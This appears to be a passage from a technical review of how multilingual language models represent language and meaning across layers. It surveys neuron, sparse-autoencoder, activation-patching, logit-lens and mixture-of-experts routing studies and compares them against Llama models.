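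In the late layer of the four-word example, the French mean is (10, 0, −5). Suppose that *chat* is (10, 1, −1) before the feed-forward network and that a neuron adds (0, 0, −4). The cosine with the French mean rises from 0.93 to nearly 1.00, so the neuron's score for this word is about 0.07. The neuron is a good candidate for type 2.

The experiments covered Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, with Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian. The researchers searched layers 1 to 20 for type 1 neurons and layers 21 to 32 for type 2, and kept the top 1,000 of each type for each language. In Llama-3-8B, type 1 neurons were most common in the first and middle layers, and type 2 neurons were mostly in the last layer. Larger movements score higher, and activations move furthest in the final layers, so the method would favour the last layer even if smaller shifts began earlier.

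Many type 2 neurons were partly language-specific, and the researchers suggest that they include some of the late-layer neurons found in earlier studies. Most type 1 neurons were not language-specific. Of all the type 1 neurons found for Dutch or Italian, three quarters were common to both. This makes sense if all languages move towards the same region but leave it in different ways.

Switching off the 1,000 type 1 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, sharply reduced the gap in similarity between translations and unrelated sentences, and random neurons had almost no effect. The researchers also asked short factual questions and looked at those the model had originally answered well:

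| | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change without type 1 neurons | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Change without random neurons | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

They conclude that moving activations into the shared region is critical for reasoning, but the results across languages don't fit this conclusion well. Dutch and Italian kept more of their alignment with English after the intervention because they started closer to it, yet they lost far more accuracy than Japanese and Korean. Some of the loss probably comes from disrupting other functions of these neurons.

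### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which limits what any count of neurons can show. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. Researchers take a layer's residual-stream vector x and train

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

so that x̂ is as close as possible to x while only a few entries of f are above zero. The list f is much longer than x. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction the feature adds. In the late layer of the four-word example, an ideal autoencoder could have (10, 0, 0) as its constant, a "cat" feature with direction (0, 1, 0) and a "French" feature with direction (0, 0, −1). *Chat*, which is (10, 1, −5), would then have a "cat" value of 1 and a "French" value of 5.

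Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, found features tied to a language in Llama 3.1 8B using only 100 sentences per language. They listed the features that were active on every sentence, then removed those that were also active on random sequences of tokens. This removed nearly all the features, since they responded to things like punctuation, and left fewer than five for each language. The strongest one for Portuguese was very active on Portuguese text and close to zero on German, Polish, Chinese and English.

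To test the features, Wong and colleagues removed the two strongest ones for a language at one layer at a time:

x′ = x − d(d · x)

where d is the feature's direction with length 1. The model's next-word predictions became much worse in that language and hardly changed in the others. English was again the exception, since removing its features had almost no effect. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled with general concepts and so spread over many features.

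As in the older neuron studies, language features were most numerous in the earliest and latest layers. But the features in the latest layers were much more active, and removing them did more damage.

These features can also control the output language. Wong and colleagues added the strongest ones to the residual stream while three models translated English sentences with prompts that didn't name the target language. Steering this way averaged 21.8 on a score that combines using the right language with translation quality, slightly above the 20.5 for steering with differences between language means. Naming the language in the prompt scored higher, at 30.8, but steering did better than prompting when the models answered questions about an English passage.

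Earlier studies showed that changing a single sparse autoencoder feature could switch the output language of Gemma-2-9B. *Multilingual Steering by Design* tested whether the autoencoder's training text matters, since most public autoencoders are trained mainly on English. It compared autoencoders trained on English Wikipedia with autoencoders trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text in 21 languages. In Gemma-2-9B, the multilingual autoencoders gave better language control and better text in both translation and summarisation. The gains in Llama-3.1-8B were smaller.

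They also proposed a way to choose the layer before any steering. They compute the correlation between every pair of language vectors and find λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table:

shared direction = λ₁ / (sum of all eigenvalues)

separation = 1 − shared direction

For three languages whose vectors all correlate at 0.8, λ₁ is 2.6 and the sum is 3, so the separation is only 0.13. At a correlation of 0.25, λ₁ is half the sum and the separation is 0.5, which is the balance point. Separation can be low even at a layer where a probe identifies every language, because it doesn't measure classification accuracy. The balance points were layers 14 and 23 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and layers 13 to 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and steering from one language to another generally worked best there.

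In Llama Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, the separation was low at every layer, even lower than in the model's own residual stream, and steering barely worked. Wong and colleagues nevertheless found useful language features in the same set. Averaging over all features scored 4.7, whereas keeping only the few that passed their filter scored 23.4, apparently because the simple average hid the language features among those that every language shares. A weak language signal in an autoencoder is therefore little evidence about the layer itself, since it may reflect the autoencoder's training text or the way researchers combine its features.

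### Tracing features across layers

A sparse autoencoder describes what one layer's vector contains. A cross-layer transcoder describes what the feed-forward networks compute. Its features read the input to the network at one layer and help to predict the output of that network and of all later ones:

z at layer k = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

predicted output at layer m = sum over k ≤ m of W_dec(k→m) · z at layer k, plus a constant

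Researchers can then estimate how strongly a feature in an early layer contributes to a later feature, and from there to the next word.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* used this tool on models trained for the purpose, on text that was 20% to 90% English, with the rest split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The researchers scored how multilingual each feature is with the same entropy as Tang and colleagues, but computed it over sequences instead of tokens. By this measure, the multilingual middle layers appeared in Llama-3.2-1B and even in a 12-layer model trained on the other four languages without English, where the score peaked at layers 5 and 6. Four-layer models showed no such peak.

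The language-specific features in the early layers often responded to single tokens rather than to a language as a whole. The tokeniser also often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the model recombined in its first layers, up to layer 3. Much of the language specificity in the lowest layers may therefore come from recognising words.

In the last layers, a small group of features largely determined the output language. Some were active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in their language, but they were mostly inactive at the start of a text, where English, French and German are hard to tell apart. The researchers traced what activated these features and found direct contributions from features in early layers and from the lookup-table vectors, so the late features were using language information already present at the start of the network.

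The tracing method treats attention and normalisation as fixed for each prompt, which makes the links between features linear by construction. It can therefore show that early features contribute, but not that the whole process is linear. The researchers also switched off the late features of one language and switched on those of another. This moved the right word in the new language well up the model's ranking, but usually further changes were needed to put it first. A few late features are therefore important for the output language, but they don't determine it alone.

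### Where language is stored and where it is used

A count of language-specific neurons shows where the model computes something that depends on the language, but it can miss layers where language information is present, because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers have added. Suppose a neuron in layer 2 adds the vector (0, 0, −1) to the residual stream at every French token, and no other neuron responds to a particular language until layer 28, where 500 neurons respond to this vector and raise the scores of French words. The count would be zero from layer 3 to layer 27 and peak at layer 28, but a probe could identify French at every layer from 2 onwards.

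Real models broadly fit this pattern. Linear probes on activations averaged over each sentence identify the input language at every layer of a small Llama, and the transcoder study traces late language features back to the first layers. The late concentration of language neurons in *CLaS-Bench* is therefore better evidence of where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses language identity to choose words than of where it stores that information, and it does not show that the early layers are language-neutral.

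However, Type 2 neurons in the late layers add to the language signal as well as responding to it. The Fisher ratio in *CLaS-Bench* also peaks late, so the signal grows where the neurons are most numerous. In the transcoder study, further training on Arabic, Chinese or German also changed the model's features most in the last layers.

Removing features from a layer is an imperfect test of how much that layer matters. Wong and colleagues found that the damage was greatest in late layers, but after an early removal, the layers above can recover the language from other tokens or from directions that the removal left alone. After a late removal, few layers remain to repair the loss, and the removed features were also stronger. Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect in the lowest layers of Vicuna. Deactivating language-specific neurons in the top layers lowered summarisation scores in other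 languages by only 1.1 points, while deactivating those in the lowest layers lowered reading comprehension scores much more. These losses aren't comparable because the tasks and scales differ, but they suggest that which layers seem to matter most depends partly on whether the test requires reading a language or writing it.

A more direct test would remove the early language features and check whether the late ones still activate. If they did, the late layers would have to recover the language from some other source. Otherwise, the early features would be their main source.

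## Testing when the output language and the meaning are fixed

Activation patching is a more precise test than removing neurons or features. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy an activation from the first run (the source) into the second (the target), and see how the second answer changes. If the answer takes on a property of the source prompt that the target prompt lacks, the copied activation must have carried it.

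### Patching a book into a lemon

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used patching to find when the output language and the meaning are fixed as Llama-2-7B translates single words. Their prompts follow the design of Wendler and colleagues. The source prompt lists five German words with their Italian translations, then gives the German word for "book", the name of the output language and an opening quotation mark, so the next word should be *libro*. The target prompt has the same format but translates from French to Chinese, and its next word should be 柠檬 ("lemon").

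The researchers copied the vector of the final quotation mark at one layer k,

hₖ(target prompt, last token) ← hₖ(source prompt, last token)

and let the layers above k finish processing the target prompt. They did this for each of the 32 layers, which they number from 0 to 31, and averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts with different words. To score an answer, they added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all its translations in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, so synonyms also counted.

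| Patched layer | Most probable answer | Language comes from | Concept comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 (lemon in Chinese) | Target prompt | Target prompt |
| 12 to 16 | *limone* (lemon in Italian) | Source prompt | Target prompt |
| 17 to 31 | *libro* (book in Italian) | Source prompt | Source prompt |

The middle row shows that the copied vector specifies the output language before it specifies the concept. The patch replaces everything the last position has collected so far, but the layers above can still read the rest of the target prompt. The copied vector must have carried the output language, because nothing in a French-to-Chinese prompt points to Italian. It can't have carried the lemon, because the source prompt is about a book. So at layer 12 the vector already specified Italian but not yet the book, and the later layers took the lemon from the target prompt. By layer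 17 the vector specified the book too.

If the concept had reached the last position first, patching the middle layers would have produced 书, the Chinese word for "book". Dumas and colleagues never saw this answer in the experiment.

Some information about Italian as the output language may reach the last position before the switch at layer 12. Layers above a patch can restore any property they still read from the target prompt, so the answer switches only once the last position has mostly finished collecting that property.

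A control experiment suggests that little of it did. Dumas and colleagues used source prompts with the same layout but with random words in random languages, which made translation impossible. Patching from these prompts at layers 0 to 11 didn't lower the model's accuracy, so the quotation mark's vector contained nothing specific to the translation task at those layers. But when the source prompt consisted only of a label and a quotation mark, accuracy fell from layer 4 onwards. From that layer, the vector seems to mark where an answer goes without specifying its language.

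### Independent or entangled?

Dumas and colleagues considered two explanations for this order. In the first, the model represents a concept independently of any language and then expresses it in the output language. In the second, it always represents a concept as belonging to a particular language, so it needs a separate mapping for every pair of input and output languages. Ten languages would require 90 mappings instead of ten ways of expressing a concept.

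They first checked whether they could change the concept without changing the output language. They patched the last token of the word to be translated, at layer k and every layer above it. They did not patch the final quotation mark because the concept builds up at that position over several layers. When the patch started anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15, the model answered 书. This result is consistent with both explanations, because the model could have translated the German *Buch* directly into Chinese.

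Averaging a concept's representation over languages can test whether the concept is independent of language. In the late layer of the four-word example, *cat* is (10, 1, 5) and *chat* is (10, 1, −5). Their average is (10, 1, 0), which keeps the meaning and cancels the language. If the meaning value had the opposite sign in French, *chat* would be (10, −1, −5) and the average would be (10, 0, 0), which cancels the meaning too. Averaging should therefore not harm translation if concepts are independent of language, but should ruin it if the two are strongly entangled.

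Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for "book" from five prompts that translated from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They patched the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt, again over 200 pairs. The probability of the right Chinese word stayed high when the patch started at layers 0 to 15, and was higher than with the single German prompt. Averaging five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words gave no improvement, so the benefit came from mixing languages. The researchers compare this effect to a majority vote, in which the other languages compensate for one whose word maps poorly onto the concept.

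However, one of the five input languages was Chinese, so the average included the vector of the Chinese answer, which could explain part of the gain. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided this problem by excluding English and both languages of the target prompt. They tested EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages, on 256 pairs of nouns and averaged over up to 42 language pairs. From early in pretraining, the patched model produced the right word for most target languages at least as often as the unpatched model did when it translated that word normally.

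Native speakers then checked the patched answers and found that some of the apparent gains came from resolving an ambiguous word or no longer copying the source word, rather than from better translation. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model answered "avocado" without patching and the expected "attorney" with it, because averaging over languages leaves only the sense they share. The unpatched model also copied the French *tour*, while patching produced "tower". These examples still support a shared concept, but they show that a rise in accuracy after averaging doesn't measure how well the model translates.

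The averaging test rules out strong entanglement, but not weaker forms. If the vectors for "book" in five languages lie close together, their average also lies close to each of them, even when each has some language-specific features. Dumas and colleagues say that finding subtler entanglement would take finer probing.

### Which models show the pattern

Dumas and colleagues repeated the last-token experiment on Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. The language came before the concept in these models too, but the lemon-in-Italian stage was weaker in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, which suggests that the two computations overlap more in those three models. Averaging over languages improved translation in all four models and in Aya-23-8B.

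They tested Gemma-2-2B only in a third experiment, in which they patched an averaged concept vector into a prompt that asks for a dictionary definition. The definitions Llama-2-7B produced this way matched reference definitions about as well as, or better than, those it wrote when prompted directly. Gemma showed the same trend. This experiment is weaker evidence about the order of layers than the others, since it tests only whether the model can use the averaged vector.

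### Phrases and whole sentences

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) extended the method to short phrases and added word order to the comparison. In French, the colour in "the green car" follows the noun, and in Dutch it comes first. The researchers took a prompt that asks for "green car" in French and patched in activations from one that asks for "red chair" in Dutch. In Llama 3 8B, the next word changed as follows:

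| Patched layer | Next word | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14 | *voiture* (French "car") | None |
| From 14 | *verte* (French "green") | Dutch word order |
| From 17 | *groene* (Dutch "green") | Dutch words |
| From 19 | *rode* (Dutch "red") | The other concept |

The output language again changed before the concept. Word order changed first, followed by language and then concept, in eight of nine combinations of three models and three grammatical constructions. In the ninth, Llama 3 switched word order and language at the same layer. Word order alone had only a small effect, though. Patching raised the average probability of a word with the new order but the old language and concept by at most 0.10, and hardly at all in mGPT, a small model trained on a balanced mix of languages.

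Since word order depends on the output language, this result also suggests that a model doesn't determine the output language all at once. It can follow Dutch grammar while its most probable next word is still French.

*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) tested complete sentences and examined individual attention heads instead of whole layers. The researchers corrupted translation prompts in two ways. They replaced the example translations either with correct translations into assorted other languages, which removes the output language but keeps the meaning, or with unrelated sentences in the right language. They then restored one head at a time to its average output on intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct next token.

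The heads that restored the language were mostly different from those that restored the meaning. In Gemma-3-12B, just under a quarter of the top 5% of language heads were also among the top 5% of meaning heads (a Jaccard index of 0.13). With 1% of the language heads switched off, the model could not keep to the target language when it translated from English. It still wrote English when it translated into English, but switching off meaning heads badly damaged those translations.

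Vectors built from the meaning heads also worked for other language pairs with little loss of quality, except when the model writes the target language poorly, as with Wolof. This is stronger evidence that language and meaning are independent than tests on single nouns can provide, but because it comes from attention heads, it is weaker evidence about the order of layers.

### A different order in factual recall?

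In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied how models complete statements such as "The capital of France is", where "France" is the subject, "capital of" is the relation and "Paris" is the answer. They tested XGLM and EuroLLM, which are decoder-only models like Llama, and Google's mT5, which has a separate encoder. They used only facts that a model got right without patching.

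They copied the last token's vector from an English prompt into a second prompt, and varied which properties the two prompts shared:

| Copied from | Copied into | Answer before the copied fact arrives | What the vector contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | *Berlin* | The relation |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es (Germany's capital is) | *Berlin*, in English | The output language |
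| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es (France's official language is) | *París*, in Spanish | The relation, but not yet the language |

In the last row, the relation comes before the language. The vector changes the question from France's language to its capital, but the answer is still in Spanish. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the order was relation, then output language, then answer. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived at about the same layers, so no order was visible. Fierro and colleagues contrast this with the finding that models fix the output language first when translating, and Dumas and colleagues also describe the two orders as opposite.

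The two results mostly agree once the parts of the two tasks are matched. In the translation experiment, both prompts ask for a translation, so the relation is the same in both and patching can't show when it arrives. The concept (lemon or book) is the content of the answer, so it corresponds to Paris and not to "capital of". In both tasks, the output language reaches the last position before the content of the answer. This fits the interpretation of Fierro and colleagues, who treat the last token as holding a function, such as "name the capital, in English", which later layers apply to the subject. In translation, the function is "translate into Italian", and the output language is the only part of it that differs between the prompts.

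The prompts still differ, because a translation prompt names the output language just before the answer and repeats it in every example, whereas a factual prompt only implies it. The models also differ, since Fierro and colleagues tested no Llama model. But the relation arrives early in Llama-3-8B too. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) patched English prompts in that model and three others, and found that the relation determined the answer 10 to 16 tested layers before the subject did. A decisive comparison would run both tasks on one model and vary the relation, the output language and the content separately.

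### Three meanings of "language-specific"

A layer can be called language-specific because it helps recognise the input language, choose the output language, or produce words in that language. Of these, only producing words reliably happens in late layers.

Models recognise the input language early. Probes on averaged activations detect it from the first layer to the last, so a high probe score near the output doesn't show that the model is recognising the language there. The input language also matters less once the concept is in place. When Körner and colleagues patched in an averaged concept, the input language of the target prompt affected accuracy much less than in ordinary translation.

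Multilingual models select the output language mostly in their middle layers. In Llama-2-7B, the choice between Italian and Chinese takes effect by layer 12 of 32. Steering results are also consistent with this, since language vectors are often effective in layers below those that separate languages best.

The choice may not happen all at once, however. Qian and Scherrer took sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last token's vector from the good run into the bad one. They recorded the first layer at which each kind of change appeared:

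| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content of the sentence | Choice between close languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

At layer 16 of Gemma, a vector from an unrelated sentence switched the output to English just as well as one from the same sentence, so the switch did not depend on content. At layer 17, only the vector from the same sentence improved the translation. In a reading-comprehension test, content also began to matter at layer 17. Accuracy rose from 22% to 71% with the vector for the right question, but stayed near the 25% expected from guessing with a vector for another question. In Llama the changes were gradual, so the one-layer gap between the effects of language and content is less certain.

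The late figures in the last column come from pairs like Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, or Ukrainian and Russian, which are much harder to tell apart than Italian and Chinese. They may therefore not contradict the translation experiment, in which the language was settled before the concept. Patching also rarely worked on these pairs. In Gemma it switched at most 12% of answers from Nynorsk to Swedish or the reverse, and at most 8% for Ukrainian and Russian, against 68 to 94% when the new language was English. The choice between closely related languages may be a late refinement, but there is little evidence that it happens at a particular layer.

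The length of the answers may also matter. Dumas and colleagues scored only the first token of a word, whereas Qian and Scherrer patched one position in the prompt and had the models write whole sentences. The models could still attend to the original name of the output language when generating each new token.

In every relevant study here, models produce the words of the output language in their late layers. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to follow correct answers to factual questions through Llama-2-7B. The English and target-language versions of the answer both rose in the ranking of candidate tokens from layer 12. From layer 28 of 32, the English version fell back while the target-language version continued to rise.

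In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same stage in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. The English answer ranked first at around layer 21, and the feed-forward networks of layers 22 to 27 did most of the conversion to the target language. In 21.7% of the wrong answers, the model had the right English answer in the middle layers but failed to convert it.

Missing vocabulary doesn't fully explain the failures. The model got 56.1% of the same words right when asked to translate them, but only 21.3% when it had to recall the fact. Both tasks used layers 22 to 27, but the average similarity of their neuron activity was only 0.5. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average activation for recall prompts from that for translation prompts and added the difference at layer 21, which raised the share of correct English answers that became correct final answers from 40% to 68%.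 So even the late conversion differs between the two tasks, which is another reason not to generalise from one to the other.

### What single words and single positions leave out

The main experiment uses picturable nouns, and its 200 pairs contain only 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts. Körner and colleagues used a wider vocabulary but also kept to nouns. Function words, which rarely pass through English in the middle layers, may follow a different order. Words with no close equivalent in other languages may also do so, such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, which Dumas and colleagues name as an untested case. Scoring the first token can also mislead, since "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token, so Körner and colleagues required the whole word to match.

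The experiments that establish the order of layers also patch only the last token, so they show when information reaches that position, not when the model first computes it. *Relation Before Entity* found information about the subject at its own token long before it determined the answer at the last one. In the lemon prompt, the meaning of *citron* could likewise be complete at its own token well before layer 16. "Language before concept" therefore describes the order in which language and concept reach the last token. Qian and Scherrer similarly warn that a patch with no effect doesn't show that a signal is absent, because other tokens may carry it.

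A patched run artificially mixes two computations, so the layers above the patch may process it differently from any ordinary prompt, and traces of the original prompt can survive. Körner and colleagues saw signs of this when they took the concept from a prompt with the same two languages as the target prompt, so that only the word differed. Accuracy was no better than in ordinary translation and often lower, particularly in languages with less training data.

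## Checking a new result against LLaMA models and other model families

Llama models are the natural comparison for a new model's curves. The table lists the main findings. Layer numbers start at 1, except in the patching row, where the researchers started at 0.

| Model (layers) | Measure | Result by layer | Relative depth | Do other results agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B (80) | Logit lens (Wendler and colleagues) | English words lead in 41–70, the output language from 71 | 0.51–0.88, then 0.89–1.00 | Yes, in smaller Llama-2 models, with the same lens |
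| Llama-2-70B (80) | Language-specific neurons (Tang and colleagues) | Most in 2 and 77–80 | 0.03 and 0.96–1.00 | Yes, in Llama-2 7B and 13B, with another selection method |
| Llama-2-7B (32) | Activation patching (Dumas and colleagues) | Output language settled by 12, concept by 17 | 0.41 and 0.56 | Same order in Llama 3 and 3.1, also with patching |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Probe on the last token (Kim and Lee) | 99.8% from 1 | 0.03–1.00 | Yes, in Llama 3.2 1B, with averaged tokens |
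| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32) | Probe, probably on single tokens (*CLaS-Bench*) | Above 99% from 14 | 0.44–1.00 | No, whole-sentence probes score high much earlier |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32) | Cosine between language vectors (*CLaS-Bench*) | Lowest in 22–32 | 0.69–1.00 | Only through other measures in the same study |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32) | Language-specific neurons (*CLaS-Bench*) | Most in 24–28 | 0.75–0.88 | Partly, since Llama-3-8B also has many in its first layers |
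| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32) | Silhouette scores (Yang and colleagues) | Meaning furthest ahead of language at 14 | 0.44 | Yes, translation retrieval also improves towards the middle |
| Llama 3.2 1B (16) | Probe on averaged tokens (Martins and Dunn) | F1 of 0.88–0.91 at every layer | 0.06–1.00 | Yes, in Llama-3.1-8B, with last tokens |

### Which agreements are independent

The lens and patching studies of Llama-2 use different methods, but four of the patching study's five authors also wrote the lens study, and both studies prompt the model with single nouns. Qian and Scherrer's results better support the order found with patching because they had Llama-3.1-8B translate whole sentences, although the changes in that model were gradual.

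*CLaS-Bench* presents its probes, language vectors, neurons and discriminant analysis as converging evidence for language-specific structure in the late layers, but all four describe the same model on web text, so they count for little more than one finding. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* adds some support from Llama 3.2 1B. Of two million features, 540 were specific to one language, mostly in the middle to late layers, while features common to 9 to 15 languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. But it selects features with the same entropy score that *CLaS-Bench* uses for neurons, so a bias in the score would affect both. The score alone doesn't determine where language-specific features appear, because *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* also uses it and finds them in the early layers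 of the same model.

The peak in cross-lingual alignment near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B has the broadest support. Retrieval and silhouette scores both compare translations, so names and numbers that appear in both versions could raise them. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) doesn't depend on that comparison. It trained probes to predict a problem's difficulty from Llama-3.1-8B's activations. On average, the probes worked best at layer 30 when tested in their training language and at about layer 16 when tested in another language (relative depths of 0.94 and 0.49). Qwen3-8B and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 showed the same trend. These layer numbers are averages of each language pair's best layer, so they don't show how much worse the probes did at other layers.

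Some late-layer results also hold in other model families. *LinguaMap* found that in Qwen-3-32B, words in the target language overtake English only after layer 55 of 64. This is a relative depth of 0.86, close to the 0.89 in Llama-2-70B.

### The mix of languages in training

A model trained on less English may have a different latent language. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to three models, each with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They used 166 words that are written with different characters in Chinese and Japanese, and had each model fill gaps in Japanese sentences.

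| Model | Training text | Language of the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2, then 100 billion more tokens, 90% of them Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese | Japanese, with almost no English |

When the output was French or Chinese, LLM-jp used the closer of its two main languages, which was English for French and Japanese for Chinese. Swallow used both, but English more than Japanese.

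In *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the test to Chinese, French and Arabic, with one adapted and one balanced model for each language. Most adapted models still relied mainly on English, while the balanced ones mostly used their own language from early on. Lucie-7B, a French-English model, sometimes favoured English, probably because some of the English test words are also French words. In translation, the balanced models' latent language first resembled the input language and then the output language, so it would be misleading to assign a single latent language to all the middle layers of such a model.

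These results are good evidence that training data changes the lens curves, but the models also differ in vocabulary. Zhong and colleagues score a word by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Llama-2 splits many Chinese and Japanese characters into three bytes each, so a word of two such characters takes six tokens. If a middle layer gives each correct byte a probability of 0.5, the word scores 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. A single-token word scores 0.5 if its token has the same probability. Swallow and LLM-jp have larger vocabularies than Llama-2, so some of their higher Japanese scores may come from tokenisation.

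Zhong and colleagues also looked for the dimensions that encode language. They averaged the change in Swallow's activations between layers 26 and 40 over 30 words. Adding this average to the activation at layer 26 changed the top tokens from English to Japanese. The average change in activations was concentrated in a few dimensions, which they take to represent language identity. But they didn't make the same comparison for English answers, so some of these dimensions may change near the output in any language.

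The latent language can also affect the content of an answer. In one example, researchers asked Llama-2 in Japanese when the Japanese school year starts. The middle layers favoured September, when American schools start, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in later layers.

Newer models show a similar effect of adaptation. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to the first token that models write when they start reasoning. Qwen-3 turned to English at an earlier layer than a Swallow model. The researchers could only separate English from non-English tokens, because Japanese and Chinese share many characters. When they read the non-English tokens from Qwen-3 and Swallow, they found that many were Chinese, which counting by script could easily have misclassified as Japanese.

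### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Researchers can therefore measure how similarly a layer treats two languages by comparing which experts the router chooses for each, instead of comparing activations.

Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses eight experts per token. They ran 1,300 parallel passages in Hebrew and English through the model, recorded how heavily each language used each expert, and computed the cosine similarity between the two usage lists at every layer. Similarity averaged 0.72 and was highest in the middle layers, so its curve is an upside-down U. The paper calls the curve U-shaped, but that shape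 describes the difference between the languages.

Nemotron-3-Nano, an Nvidia model that mixes several kinds of layer, had an average similarity of 0.82. Its similarity was also lowest in the last layers, but it did not dip at the start as Qwen's did.

In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) had already found the Qwen pattern using a different measure and 12 languages. Both studies test the same model, so their agreement is evidence about Qwen, not about mixture-of-experts models in general. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) also reports that routing similarity is highest in the middle layers for English, Chinese and Arabic.

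The other three models that Bandarkar and colleagues tested follow the pattern less neatly:

- OLMoE, trained on English only, shows it for French and Chinese but not for most other languages.
- Phi-3.5-MoE shows it only after the first two layers, because its first layer sends every language to the same few experts.
- GPT-OSS-20B is the only one whose routing differs more between languages in the first layers than in the last.

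A comparison of topics supports the idea that the middle layers depend less on language. Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing for medical and mathematical text differed from routing for general text most in the middle layers, where routing differs least between languages. They also steered the routers towards middle-layer experts that are active on English text from the same subject. This raised scores in other languages by 1 to 2%, while interventions outside the middle layers lowered them.

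Further training can change these curves. Bar Joseph and colleagues continued training both models on text that was 60% Hebrew and 40% English, which raised Nemotron's average similarity from 0.82 to 0.96. They also report that the share of Qwen's experts common to both languages rose from 44% to 68%. That increase is hard to interpret because they averaged each numbered expert over all layers, and expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next.

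### Fine-tuning on a single language

Training on one language can have the opposite effect. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on maths problems in one language at a time. They measured alignment with their interlingual local overlap score, which combines two quantities for each language:

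overlap = 2BR / (B + R)

B is the share of sentences with at least five other languages among their ten nearest neighbours, and R is the share of all other languages that appear among the neighbours of any sentence.

After fine-tuning, the overlap was below its original level from layer 4 onward in Llama and from layer 6 onward in Gemma. When the researchers froze the first 12 layers during fine-tuning, the overlap stayed near its original level in every layer, but this result is informative only for the layers above the frozen ones.

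Freezing also helped accuracy in languages outside the training data. These are Llama's scores after fine-tuning on English:

| Test language | Before | All layers trained | First 12 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.6% | 43.2% | 46.8% |
| Bengali | 11.6% | 6.4% | 20.4% |
| Average of ten languages other than English | 10.4% | 20.4% | 26.7% |

However, freezing the early layers can reduce accuracy in the training language. After fine-tuning on Swahili, Llama solved 30.8% of the Swahili problems with every layer trained and 22.8% with the first 12 frozen. A specialised model may therefore have a low alignment curve because of its fine-tuning, so it is better to compare the base model with published curves.

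### Alignment without joint training

All of these models were trained on text in more than one language, even if only by accident. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* tests models trained separately, each on a single language. Most of its experiments use Goldfish, a family of small models with separate vocabularies. The researchers ran parallel sentences through the models for nine languages and computed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for all 36 language pairs. In the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for shuffled sentence pairs. Five larger models from different research groups, each with about a billion parameters, gave 0.71 and 0.18.

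Shuffling also removes matches in sentence length, names and numbers, so meaning can't explain the whole gap. English text in the other corpora is an unlikely explanation, since it made up at most 0.1% of the sampled lines.

CKA ignores rotations, however, and without any adjustment the nearest sentence was the right translation only 0.2% of the time. The researchers then looked for a rotation (or reflection) W that maps one model's activations X onto the other's, Y:

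minimise ‖XW − Y‖², with WᵀW = I

A constrained linear map between the two models' activations, fitted on about 4,000 sentence pairs, raised retrieval to 88.7% on about 1,000 other pairs. A more flexible linear map reached only 81.4%, which suggests that the two models' activations have much the same shape.

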